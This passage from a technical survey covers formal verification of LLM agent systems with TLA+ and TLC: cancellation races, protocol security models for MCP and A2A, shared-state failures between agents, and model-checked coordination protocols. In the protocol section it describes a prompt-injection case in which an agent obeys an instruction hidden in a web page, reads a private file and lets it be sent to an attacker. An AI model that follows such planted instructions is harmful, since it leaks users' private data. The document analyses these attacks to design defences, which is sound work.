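Sometimes the program does depend on content. If it runs tests on an agent's code and continues only when they pass, the model keeps the result as a choice between "pass" and "fail" and leaves out the code. If a rule treats text from the web differently from text the user typed, the model must label each piece of text with its origin.

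The model should use small limits in place of large ones so that TLC can reach them. A budget of 100,000 tokens (the units of text that LLM providers charge for) might become a budget of three, with each call using one.

This kind of model cannot show whether an answer is true or a prompt is effective. Phoenix's practitioner's guide, *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, leaves those questions to ordinary evaluations of the LLM.

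### An illustration: cancelling an agent

This small specification is an invented example in which a user can stop an agent while it is working. The LLM proposes a tool call, which the program puts in a queue. The program later starts the call, and the call finishes when the tool replies. The specification allows one call at a time.

```
vars == <<status, call>>
Init == status = "running" /\ call = "none"

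Propose == /\ status = "running" /\ call = "none"
           /\ call' = "queued"
           /\ UNCHANGED status
Cancel  == /\ status = "running"
           /\ status' = "stopped"
           /\ UNCHANGED call
Start   == /\ call = "queued"
           /\ call' = "active"
           /\ UNCHANGED status
Finish  == /\ call = "active"
           /\ call' = "none"
           /\ UNCHANGED status
Halted  == /\ status = "stopped" /\ call # "active"
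           /\ UNCHANGED vars

Next == Propose \/ Cancel \/ Start \/ Finish \/ Halted
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`Propose` is the only part of the specification that represents the LLM. It records whether and when the LLM requests a tool call, but not which tool, because the requirements below treat every tool alike. `Halted` prevents TLC from reporting a stopped agent as a deadlock.

The first requirement is that no call starts after the user has stopped the agent:

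```
NoLateStart ==
  [][(call # "active" /\ call' = "active")
       => status = "running"]_vars
```

It fails in three steps:

| Step | Status | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | running | none |
| Propose | running | queued |
| Cancel | stopped | queued |
| Start | stopped | active |

`Cancel` stops the agent from proposing anything new, but the call already in the queue still runs. If that call sends an email or a payment, the email or payment goes out after the user has pressed "stop".

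Adding `status = "running"` to the guard of `Start` fixes the error. A call that is still queued when the agent stops then stays in the queue permanently. The real program has to check the status and start the call in one atomic step, because otherwise the user could cancel between the two.

The requirement has to describe a step, because an invariant could not have revealed this error. The model reaches the same six combinations of status and call with or without the repair, which removes only the step from a queued call to an active one after stopping. "Stopped" with an active call remains reachable because the user may cancel while a call is already running.

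A shorter version of `NoLateStart`, `[][Start => status = "running"]_vars`, also fails before the repair. But after the repair, the definition of `Start` contains `status = "running"`, so the formula is true by definition. It would still pass if somebody later added a second action that started calls without checking `status`.

The second requirement is that a stopped agent eventually has no call in progress:

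```
(status = "stopped") ~> (call # "active")
```

This requirement fails even in the repaired design. After Propose, Start and Cancel, the call is still active, and `Spec` does not require it to finish. Adding `WF_vars(Finish)` makes the requirement true by assuming that tool calls return.

That assumption concerns somebody else's software, and a tool that hangs would break it. The designer can instead add a timeout, which relies on the program's own clock and changes an active call to "none", and require only that the call finish or time out. The check passes again, but it now shows less, because "no active call" means only that the program has stopped waiting. The payment may still go through at the other end. If that matters, the state needs another value for a call whose outcome is unknown.

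The second requirement cannot replace the first. With `WF_vars(Finish)`, it passes in the faulty design as well, since the late call eventually finishes.

### Models of orchestrators

Engineers were modelling groups of agents in TLA+ long before LLMs. In *Formal specification and validation of multi-agent behaviour using TLA+*, Taibi (2008) specified individual agents and then combined their behaviours into a coalition, which forms so that one agent can delegate some of its tasks. He checked the result with TLC on the blocks world, a traditional exercise in which agents rearrange stacks of blocks.

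Phoenix's guide, which is more recent, also models the LLM as a nondeterministic choice, so each agent may either succeed or fail. In its TLA+ specification, a supervisor delegates tasks to specialist agents, retries the ones that fail, and calls in a person when an agent has used up its retries. Phoenix explains that TLC would find any sequence in which two agents fail and the retry logic deadlocks, but gives no results from running TLC.

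Tracing the actions by hand shows that the specification allows a sequence in which failures are never handled. With two agents, a budget of two delegations, and one retry allowed per agent, the supervisor can delegate to both agents and have both fail. A retry needs a delegation left in the budget, and both have been used. Calling in a person requires an agent to have used its retry, and neither has. Combining the results requires at least one success, so no action is possible.

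A larger budget avoids that deadlock but exposes the fault from the cancellation example. If the budget allows three delegations, and agent A succeeds while agent B fails, the supervisor may combine the results and mark itself done. B can then start work again, because the retry action never checks whether the supervisor has finished. Both of the specification's invariants still hold, since they cover only the budget and the retry limit. A check that the supervisor always terminates would fail, because the specification has no fairness condition.

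These faults are easy to repair. They also show why a published specification counts for little until somebody has run a checker on it.

#### Thirty properties and no check

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, offer a more general design. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), Google's standard for delegating work between agents. Their design has two parts:

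- The *host agent* takes a user's request and uses an LLM to divide it into a graph of sub-tasks. It sends each sub-task to a tool or another agent and combines the results.
- The *task lifecycle* gives each sub-task one of eleven states, such as "ready", "in progress", "retry scheduled" or "canceled", and describes the moves between them.

They then state 16 properties of the host agent and 14 of the task lifecycle in temporal logic. One safety property allows a sub-task to start only after everything it depends on has completed. Two other properties require every call over A2A or MCP to receive a response eventually, with a timeout counting as the end of a call. The second requirement in the cancellation example relies on this assumption.

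In their case study, Allegrini and colleagues match the properties to places in the design where each could block an attack. They do not report running a model checker, and they leave it to future work to derive models from code automatically and check them.

Checking would probably have changed the list of properties, because some of them conflict. The paper's example is a financial planner in which one agent gathers market data, a second calculates risk and a third invests the money. If the data sub-task fails permanently, the risk calculation that depends on it can never start. One property forbids any reply to the user until the host has invoked every sub-task, but another requires that every request eventually gets a reply. Unless the host abandons the plan and makes a new one, it cannot satisfy both, and the user never learns that the data was unavailable.

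Cancellation causes a smaller conflict. Under one property, every sub-task that the host is dispatching must eventually reach "in progress". But the design lets a user cancel a sub-task at various points, after which it stays canceled permanently. If dispatch is one of those points, the property is false.

### Checking one plan at a time

Another approach is to model only the plan an LLM has written, not the surrounding program. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) did this for plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. An LLM translated each plan from English into a state graph and a temporal formula that is true if the goal is eventually reached. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, each action became a change to those variables that could happen only under certain conditions, and a counter kept the actions in order. NuSMV, a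 symbolic model checker, then decided whether the plan was valid.

For comparison, the same LLMs also judged the plans directly, without any formal model.

| LLM | Method | Correct verdicts | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translate and check | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge directly | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Translate and check | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | Judge directly | 99.6% | 0% |

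Both LLMs were more accurate when asked directly than when used with model checking. The table understates the gap because Ramani and colleagues exclude unusable outputs from the accuracy figures. Counting those outputs as wrong would lower GPT-5's score with checking to about 89 per cent. GPT-5 also took three times as long with checking.

These numbers mainly measure translation, because a plan in a fixed order has only one path. NuSMV had no interleavings to search and was in effect simulating the plan. The case for translating anyway is that it gives a person a formal model to inspect, which a bare verdict does not. But the model has to represent the plan accurately, and Ramani and colleagues found several models that passed without fully capturing the plan's intent.

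Other translation results are worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying, checking and enforcing what LLM agents do. It cites one benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of LLM translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning. Four of the 38 studies apply model checking to agents, and two of those are available only as preprints. The review rates one of these preprints, a 2026 framework that combines temporal logic with state machines, as at high risk of bias, partly because its evaluation was thin and covered a single domain, and it made claims without numbers. The framework's results therefore need independent repetition before anyone relies on them.

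The review also found that most methods for checking agents before they act need a finite workflow fixed in advance, which an agent that decides its next step as it goes does not have. Modelling the LLM as a nondeterministic choice avoids this problem because the engineer only needs to know which actions the program accepts. One check then covers every plan the LLM could make from those actions, within the model's bounds.

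### Models of agent communication protocols

The most extensive checks so far concern the standards themselves. A standard such as A2A already resembles a state machine. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of version 1.0.0, divides an interaction into six stages and models them as a state machine. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Before that, the agent doing the work may pause to ask for more input, and the task resumes when the client answers. Nothing limits the number of pauses, so the property "every task eventually ends" would fail for the same reason it did for the writer and the reviewer.

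Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, built TLA+ models of five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and used TLC to check them against eleven security principles. Their models keep three kinds of action apart:

- protocol actions, which an honest participant takes
- environment actions, such as a credential expiring or a connection failing
- adversary actions, such as hiding instructions in a tool's output or forging a list of an agent's abilities

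A trace therefore shows whether a failure needs an attacker or can happen in normal use. TLC checked each principle in a separate run because it would otherwise have stopped at the first violation.

Zheng and Zhang counted 33 violations in the protocol models. How much each one means depends on the principle. One requires that whenever a session is closed, its credentials are already revoked:

```
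session_state[s] = "CLOSED" => credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

Written as an invariant, the principle that a closed session must have no valid credentials rejects a protocol that closes the session and revokes the credentials one step later. That may be the right standard, since an attacker could use the gap, but a `~>` ("leads to") property would accept the delay because it only requires that revocation eventually follow. Another principle requires at least as many audit records as messages, so two records of one message and none of the next would satisfy it.

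What a violation shows also depends on whether the protocol states the requirement. MCP requires servers to sanitise the output of tools, and Zheng and Zhang found that the reference software breaks this rule by not doing so. A2A sets no limit on the powers one agent may delegate to another, so a violation there shows a gap in the design. When a protocol omits a rule, its model has no guard to enforce it, and TLC's search does little more than confirm the omission.

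#### From the wording of a standard to a test

Later in 2026, the same two researchers and three others extended the work in a system called AgentThread. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, describe how it gets from English to TLA+:

1. People collect the documents, schemas and reference code for each protocol, and rank them in case they disagree.
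2. Software with some machine assistance extracts each clause that affects behaviour. It records who must act and whether the clause says "must", "should" or "may", and rejects any clause whose wording does not appear in the source.
3. The accepted clauses become typed records of who may do what and when, and a compiler turns these into actions and invariants.
4. TLC searches for violations. Where a trace corresponds to something real software can do, AgentThread replays it against that software.

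Some clauses of the standard have more than one reasonable reading. AgentThread turns each such clause into a nondeterministic action, so TLC explores every reading. Nondeterminism therefore represents uncertainty about what the standard means, as well as about what an LLM or attacker will do. If the standard's text does not settle which behaviour is correct, Zheng and colleagues label the failure an ambiguity.

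The 35 findings reported for the five protocols are supported by 80 tests on real software. Not all 35 are protocol violations, because only a failure to meet a "must" counts as one, and the findings also include missing recommendations and design gaps.

The researchers make better use of TLC in their models of combined protocols. A further 30 failures appeared only when they connected protocols or servers they had first modelled separately. In their motivating example, from the security company Snyk, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read local files. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page and reads a private file, and the first server sends the contents to the attacker. Each call is valid by itself, and neither server is responsible for the sequence.

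The TLA+ model can omit the wording of the hidden instruction. If the modeled LLM may choose any permitted call, it can fetch a page, read a file and send the file out, so TLC would find this sequence of calls regardless of what text would cause a real LLM to make them. To block the sequence, the program has to restrict the calls themselves, for example by requiring the user's consent to read a file once text from the web has entered the conversation. The state needs only two true-or-false variables for this, one for whether outside text has arrived and one for whether the user has agreed.

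Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for enforcing such a rule across protocols. The two studies share their first two authors and much of their method, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The tests on real software are the stronger evidence because they show that the behaviour can occur outside the model.

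## What goes wrong when AI agents share state?

Agents can ruin one another's work when one changes shared data while another is still working from the old version. This can happen without an attacker, a broken tool or a wrong answer from an LLM. In a June 2026 preprint, Khan defines four failures of shared state in TLA+, proves that certain safeguards prevent them, and tries some of the safeguards with real LLMs.

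The model consists of agents, a shared memory divided into cells, and a registry of currently available tools. An agent begins each operation by reading some cells and the registry, both of which may change while its LLM generates its output. The agent's write then takes effect in one step and adds a record to a log. The length of the log is the clock, so a read before any write has time 0, and the first write has time 1.

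### Stale generation

In *stale generation*, an agent finishes an operation after another agent has changed something it read. For a log `h`, the definition looks like this in TLA+:

```
StaleGeneration(h) ==
  \E i, j \in 1..Len(h) :
    /\ h[i].agent # h[j].agent
    /\ \E c \in h[i].read_set \cap h[j].write_set :
         /\ h[i].read_time  < h[j].write_time
         /\ h[j].write_time < h[i].write_time
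         /\ h[i].read_values[c] # h[j].write_values[c]
```

The symbol `\cap` means intersection, so `c` is a cell that operation i read and operation j wrote. The last three lines require that j's write fall between i's read and i's write, and that the value j wrote differ from the value i read.

TLC finds a five-state trace in which two agents share a single cell that starts empty. One agent reads the empty cell. The other begins an operation and writes a value. The first agent then writes a result based on its earlier read.

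The lost update in the two-agent counter also fits the definition. Its log has two records:

| Record | Agent | Read time | Count read | Write time | Count written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If i is B's operation and j is A's, the times are 0 < 1 < 2, and B read 0 where A wrote 1. If B had read after A's write, B's read time would be 1, and the first comparison would be 1 < 1, which is false.

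Stale generation can happen even when nobody overwrites anything. In Khan's opening example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. Meanwhile the user uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th. To prevent this, the program has to check whether anything the agent read has changed. The compare-and-swap repair for the counter would not help if it checked only the booking record, because no one else has touched that record.

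An agent can write based on stale data even if every agent is guaranteed to start from an up-to-date snapshot of the memory. TLC found a counterexample after exploring 1,934 states. In the trace, the slow agent's reading was correct at time 0 but out of date by the time the agent wrote.

### Phantom tools, cascades and reordering

A *phantom tool* is a tool that an agent chooses from the registry but that is removed before the agent finishes. TLC's trace has four states: the start, the agent's read, the tool's removal, and the agent's write, which includes a call to the missing tool.

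A *causal cascade* begins when the system undoes an operation. Suppose a planner writes a plan, an executor acts on it, and the system then withdraws the plan. If the executor's result remains, it depends on a plan that is no longer in effect. Each record represents this with a flag for whether the operation was aborted and a set of the earlier operations whose results it used. The failure occurs when an operation that was not aborted has an aborted one in its set, so it can happen with just two operations.

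Ordinary logs often omit these dependencies. For such logs, Khan offers a cruder test that flags any value an agent read but no surviving operation wrote. This can raise false alarms, because a value in memory from the start also has no recorded writer.

*Tool-effect reordering* happens inside one operation, when the system carries out an agent's effects in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them. TLC's trace has only three states because the model allows any order.

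All four have relatives in database theory.

| Failure | Database relative | What differs for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A transaction would get a different value if it read again | Generation may last minutes, with nothing locked |
| Phantom tool | A repeated query returns different rows | The set of available tools changes, not the data |
| Causal cascade | Aborting one transaction forces others to abort | Nobody can recall an email or a payment that has gone out |
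| Tool-effect reordering | Parts of a transaction take effect separately | The effects may again be irreversible |

Khan's summary describes the failures as classical. The TLC traces therefore confirm that the model can produce the failures as defined, but they are not discoveries like the 35-step DynamoDB trace. Small bounds are enough for this purpose because each failure remains possible when idle agents join the system. For most claims that a failure cannot happen, the preprint relies on proofs instead.

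### The levels from L0 to L4

A system could prevent any combination of the four failures, which gives 16 possibilities. Khan arranges five of these combinations in a chain, where each level prevents one more failure than the level below. Khan chose this order on practical grounds from the 24 that would work.

| Level | Newly prevented | Safeguard | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | None | Real LLMs |
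| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check before each write | Real LLMs |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Aborting an operation also aborts everything that used its results | Sessions with real LLMs, replayed |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Effects take place in the order the agent issued them | Simulated schedules, and tool calls from real LLMs |
| L4 | Phantom tool | The system fixes the tool's definition at the read, or checks it before the write | Simulated schedules |

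Verus checks 274 separate claims in this work, including that the detectors (programs that search a log for the failures) match their definitions, and that the safeguard at each level works in every reachable state for any number of agents. For cascades, the detector checked is the cruder test. TLAPS also confirmed that each level includes the ones below it, which follows almost immediately from how the levels are defined.

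The proofs assume that beginning an operation and committing its writes are each indivisible. The running programs rely for this on a lock from Rust's standard library, which the proofs assume works correctly. The proofs also assume that no agent is malicious and that the shared memory has a single copy. The TLA+ model therefore excludes a fifth failure, in which agents read conflicting copies of the same data. A separate Verus proof covers a simple case of this failure.

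For L2, L3 and L4, simulations ran 1,000 schedules designed to cause the relevant failure. Every run failed without the safeguard, and none failed with it. This shows that the code does what the proofs predict, but the simulations don't measure how often such schedules occur.

The L2 safeguard also handled 600 sessions in which one LLM made a plan, a second (the executor) acted on it, and a third could withdraw it. The share of sessions with a withdrawal ranged from zero with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.5 per cent with Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, the unguarded program kept a result that depended on the withdrawn plan, and the guarded one removed it. The safeguard was certain to succeed here because it deletes everything that used a withdrawn plan. These deletions removed a fifth of the executor's results.

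Khan is an independent researcher working alone, and the preprint names no journal or conference that has accepted it. Anyone can check the proofs by rerunning Verus on the public code, so this matters more for the rest of the paper. No tool can check whether the definitions describe real agent systems well or whether the experiments were fair. An outside reader might also have caught that one section still says the L2 model has no proven link to executable code, although a later section presents that link.

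### Lost data in deer-flow and Letta

ByteDance's deer-flow is built on LangGraph, a widely used library for agent programs. In LangGraph, the steps of a program share named pieces of state. By default, a new value replaces the old one. A programmer can instead attach a *reducer*, a function that merges the new value into the old.

In May 2026 a user reported that deer-flow's to-do list was visible while the agent worked but vanished when it finished. LangChain's *todo list* guide, from the company behind LangGraph, describes such a list as a plan that the agent works through and the interface uses to show progress. In deer-flow, a later step returned an empty list, and LangGraph replaced the accumulated list with it without showing an error. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Both survived when deer-flow's own reducer was in place.

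Adding the reducer created a conflict with a standard LangChain component, which declares the same list with a different type. Removing the reducer brings back the original bug. All the components have to agree on how the list may change. Verus proves that in a simplified model of LangGraph's state, a reducer that appends never loses a contribution, while the default behaviour can lose one.

This is good evidence that silent overwriting occurs in real applications, but weaker evidence about long generation phases. The later step erases the list whenever it returns an empty value, so the bug does not require an unlucky order of events. Khan also does not claim that the bug meets the exact definition of stale generation.

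Another experiment, which used Letta, is closer to the two-agent counter. Letta gives agents persistent memory and lets several of them share a block of text. According to its documentation, simultaneous edits can lose updates. In each of six rounds, four agents each tried to add a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

Khan does not count these as stale generation either, because Letta shows each agent the current text at every generation step. That reason is not fully convincing, since another agent can still write during the step, and an edit that erases another agent's addition must have started from a version without it. The old version might have come from the LLM's prompt or from a read inside Letta's memory tool, and the experiment does not show which.

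### LangGraph runs tool calls out of order

An LLM can request several tool calls in one turn. ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running them, starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. Some users want parallel calls, while others want to prevent them. In *Parallel tool calling in Langgraph*, rdeneva asked how an agent could make them, and one reply recommended ToolNode. The forum question *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel* comes from a user whose program sometimes fetches a database's structure and checks a query at the same time.

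Khan gave three LLMs a task with five tools that had to run in order: create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index, and open the service to live traffic. The prompt did not ask for parallel calls.

| LLM | Turns with several calls at once | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

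When GPT-4o mini requested several calls, it listed them in the right order. ToolNode then let the fastest call finish first, so the program opened live traffic to a database that did not yet exist. LangGraph returns the results in the order of the requests, so a developer reading the transcript would see five successful calls in the correct sequence, with no sign of the problem.

The tools were stand-ins that waited for a set time and had no real effects. When every tool took equally long, no reordering occurred. The result of 22 out of 30 therefore depends on the chosen delays and does not estimate how often reordering happens in real applications. The fault can still occur outside the test, since it needs only the released version of ToolNode and tools that run at different speeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided it by requesting one call at a time, but a designer cannot count on another LLM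 to do the same.

Running the calls one by one removed the fault in all 33 turns with several calls, but it loses the time that parallel calls save. The documentation for Strands Agents, another framework, describes both modes and recommends the sequential one when a tool depends on the effects of an earlier tool.

Verus proves a more flexible version of the safeguard, in which calls run at the same time but the system releases their effects in order. The system can hold back writes to its own memory this way, but it can't hold back an email that an outside tool sends as soon as it runs, so calls to such tools have to wait their turn.

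### How often does stale generation occur?

Three small workloads gave very different rates with GPT-4o, using Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen and 100 sessions each.

| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | The planner writes, then the executor reads | 1% |
| Triage | One agent reports a fault, a second sets its priority, a third resolves it | 35% |
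| Edit and review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% |

The first and last workloads are deliberate extremes, because strict turns nearly rule out the failure and two early reads guarantee it. Only the triage rate could have come out very differently, and it describes one arrangement of three agents. Khan presents the rates as a check that the detector can tell workloads apart, not as an estimate for deployed systems.

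A second experiment used six scenarios modelled on public templates. Five had no shared memory that agents could rewrite, and the detector found nothing in their 500 sessions. The sixth gave a planner, an executor and a monitor a shared workspace, and 90 of its 100 sessions contained stale generation. The preprint acknowledges that this contrast follows from the definition of stale generation, which requires a shared cell. The 90 per cent rate is more informative, because nobody had designed the sixth scenario to fail.

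By contrast, the detector found no stale generation in the records it could process from other people's systems. These were 600 of 1,242 runs from MAST-Data, a public collection of annotated agent runs from seven frameworks. Few of those 600 runs involved an agent that read shared data and wrote later, so stale generation had little opportunity to occur. The other 642 runs remain unchecked. Khan also looked for a deployed framework that keeps an old reading throughout a long generation phase, and did not find one.

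Many current systems probably avoid stale generation because their agents exchange messages or take turns. Agents that run in parallel in a shared workspace don't have that protection.

### What does prevention cost?

L1 has two main safeguards. With *locking*, an agent must obtain the cells before it reads them and holds them until it has written. With *snapshot isolation*, agents work freely, and the system rejects a write if another agent has changed something the writer read. Repeating the three workloads with each safeguard gave these rates of stale generation:

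| Safeguard | Plan and execute | Triage | Edit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The remaining 3 per cent came from operations that wrote nothing. The agent that sets priorities read the first version of a ticket and passed its conclusion on in a message. The reporter then rewrote the ticket. Because the agent had made no write that could be rejected, the system never checked what it had read. A stricter variant, *serializable* snapshot isolation, also checks operations that only read.

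Locking raised the cost of a session only in the triage workload, by a factor of 1.6 with GPT-4o and just over 2.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan rounds the higher figure up to a maximum of 2.3. He found no clear extra cost for snapshot isolation when he compared average sessions, but a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions showed that it used about 8 per cent more tokens in the plan-and-execute workload.

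These figures probably understate the overhead of prevention. In edit and review, both safeguards discarded the reviewer's write in every session, which prevented a stale review but left no review at all. A team that needs one would have to make another attempt. The 8 per cent figure comes from a study that set the chance of a rejected write at 5 per cent instead of relying on real conflicts. The main overhead runs are labelled "serializable", but they repeat an experiment that used the weaker variant, and their prevention rate on triage is still 97 per cent.

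A separate test with GPT-4o mini counted the cost of retries, with up to 16 agents competing for the same cells. Across 155 pairs of sessions, the extra tokens closely followed a straight line:

extra cost ≈ 1.08 × share of attempts rejected

Each rejection wastes about one generation. The bill rises by about 11 per cent if the system rejects one attempt in ten, and by about 54 per cent if it rejects half of them. This is the most useful of the cost results because a team can count its own rejections and calculate its own increase.

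### Does it matter that an LLM's output varies?

Khan treats what an LLM writes as determined by what it has read and which tools it can see, but real LLMs can give different answers to the same input. The main objection is that an agent that read stale data might have written the same thing after reading fresh data, in which case the detector would report a failure that made no difference.

Khan accepts this objection and gives several replies. Some production systems for long-running programs recover from a crash by replaying recorded results, so in those systems the inputs determine each history. The definitions also apply to recorded histories. An LLM whose output varies produces many histories, and the detector can classify each one. Finally, the TLA+ model and the proofs don't use the assumption, because they allow an agent to write any value.

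The last reply is the strongest, because a safeguard that works for every possible output also works for a random one. A nondeterministic choice can stand in for an LLM for the same reason. The reply about replay is weaker, because replaying an answer reproduces only what the LLM wrote, not what it would have written from newer data.

To measure how often a stale reading changes a decision, Khan gave agents the same prompt with the old value and then with the new one.

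| Agent's task | Decision changed |
|---|---|
| Set a fault's priority, in a controlled test | 150 of 200 |
| Review a document | 43 of 43 |
| Resolve a fault | 18 of 33 |
| Write a definition | 0 of 100 |

An LLM judged whether the free-text answers in the last three rows differed in substance. A person who coded 60 of the cases without seeing its judgments agreed with the LLM on 59.

The reviewer depends entirely on the document, while the editor who writes the definition hardly uses what it read. Of the 143 reports of stale generation in edit and review, only the reviewer's 43 mattered. Khan therefore suggests that a system use the agent's role to estimate how likely a stale reading is to change the result, and reject the write only if that likelihood is above some threshold. Such estimates would need fresh measurements for each application, and the proofs don't cover this filter. If it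 wrongly lets a write through, the system loses the guarantee that L1 was meant to provide.

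## Do model-checked coordination protocols make AI agents more reliable?

Model-checked coordination protocols probably make AI agents more reliable, at least when several agents share resources and have to wait for one another. The best evidence comes from TraceFix, a system that Xia and colleagues published in May 2026. It uses an LLM and TLC to design a *coordination protocol*, the rules by which agents exchange messages and take turns with shared resources. In an experiment on 15 simulated tasks, agents got stuck in 14.1 per cent of runs when their protocol had passed TLC, compared with 31.1 per cent when TLC had rejected it.

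### From a task description to a protocol

TraceFix starts with a task described in English, such as two builders who compile code in parallel but share a library. Claude Opus 4.6 then designs the protocol:

1. It lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels between agents, including which messages each channel may carry. Xia and colleagues call this list the *topology*. A program checks it for mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that does not exist.
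2. It writes a PlusCal process for each agent, which sends and receives messages and takes and releases locks. Where an agent will have to make a decision, the process uses `either`/`or`.
3. TLC checks every order of steps and every choice, with at most three messages waiting in any channel by default.
4. If TLC finds a violation, Claude reads the trace and edits the PlusCal. The topology stays the same. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds no violation.

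Each agent then receives its PlusCal process word for word as instructions in its prompt. While the agents work, a program called a *runtime monitor* watches them and blocks any message or lock request that the topology does not allow.

TLC checks four main properties:

| Property | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two agents hold the same lock |
| Freedom from deadlock | No agent can act, but some have not finished |
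| No orphan locks | Agents finish without releasing a lock |
| Drained channels | Every agent has finished, but a message is still waiting |

All four are safety properties. Xia and colleagues leave out liveness because agent protocols often contain loops that may legitimately go on forever, such as one in which a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. Requiring every run to end would rule out those protocols.

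This is a good reason not to require termination unconditionally, but a designer could still require it if the protocol limits rejections, as in the earlier reviewer example. The omission is also less serious because TLC explores the branch in which every other agent finishes, so a permanently stuck agent usually shows up as a deadlock. The checks can still miss a loop with no exit, or an agent that never gets its turn because others keep taking the lock.

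### A deadlock in a survey paper

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer approves or returns their sections, and an editor assembles the paper. The protocol has six locks and 17 channels.

TLC found a deadlock in the first draft and returned a 97-step trace. The data analyst handles one request from each researcher and finishes. The reviewer then asks researcher D for a revision. D revises the section and sends the analyst a new request, but the analyst has already finished and never reads it.

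| Agent | What it is waiting for |
|---|---|
| Data analyst | Nothing, because it has finished |
| Researcher D | New figures from the data analyst |
| Reviewer | D's revised section |
| Editor | The reviewer's final approval |

The trace is long partly because TLC reports a deadlock only when no agent can move, so the other agents first have to finish their work or get stuck too.

The analyst had stopped after a fixed number of requests, much like the two-phase commit manager that only counted messages. The first repair lets it accept requests from any researcher in any order and keep a separate record of which researchers are done. The reviewer had a similar fault because it counted approvals. The second repair gave it a record for each researcher too. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

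Any revision adds a request that the analyst's fixed count does not allow for, so this bug did not depend on rare timing, and a test with one rejected section would probably have exposed it. TLC's advantage here was that it did not require anyone to think of that test.

### Results of the design stage

Xia and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 48 tasks, with 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. All 48 protocols eventually passed TLC. Thirty (62.5 per cent) passed at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 protocols for easy tasks passed at the first attempt, compared with 4 of the 16 for hard tasks. Designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

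There were 29 repair attempts in total:

| Reason for the repair | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | 20 |
| TLC ran out of time | 5 |
| PlusCal syntax error | 3 |
| Message left in a channel | 1 |

Six of the deadlocks came from an agent that finished too early, like the data analyst. Another seven came from the placement of labels. Suppose an agent should wait for a message from either A or B:

```
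either { fromA: receive(A) }
or     { fromB: receive(B) }
```

The labels make choosing a branch and receiving a message separate steps, so the agent can choose to wait for A when only B is going to write. Without the labels, both happen in one step, and the agent can choose a branch only if its message has arrived. A real agent could make the same mistake by calling a tool that waits on one channel.

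The nine tasks with locks but no channels, including the dining philosophers, all passed at the first attempt. The standard remedy is to take locks in a fixed order, which LLMs reproduce reliably. One of Xia and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their conclusion that every failure came from the use of channels. In a software task with 19 channels, a developer locked the code repository and then the build server, while the agent that runs the tests locked them in the opposite order. Claude applied the fixed-order rule in the tasks with only locks, but not in this larger one.

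### Four ways to run the agents

Xia and colleagues then ran all 48 tasks in simulation under four arrangements, or runtimes:

- *Monitored*: agents follow the protocol in their prompts, and the monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the topology.
- *Mediator*: a central program handles every lock and message for the agents, so they cannot break the coordination rules.
- *Prompt-only*: agents have the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but nothing enforces the topology.
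- *Chat-only*: agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

They used two small OpenAI models, three levels of deliberately injected tool failures, and three repetitions, which makes 48 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 runs. These are the results with the stronger model, gpt-5-mini:

| Runtime | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use | Runs meeting every objective | Average share of objectives met |
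|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 4.5% | 1.9% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Monitored | 8.8% | 3.2% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 7.3% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 61.2% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

In the table, the mediator had about half as many stuck runs as the monitored runtime. This contradicts Xia and colleagues' claim on their project page that the monitored runtime matches or beats the others on every metric.

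The mediator nevertheless completed far fewer tasks. More than 55 per cent of its runs missed at least one objective, but only 4.5 per cent got stuck, so deadlock explains few of its failures. According to Xia and colleagues, the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it left the remaining objectives unfinished. An agent in the monitored runtime could try something else, as long as its messages and locks stayed within the topology. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because Xia and colleagues also report that the ranking of the runtimes was stable across levels of injected failure, including runs with none.

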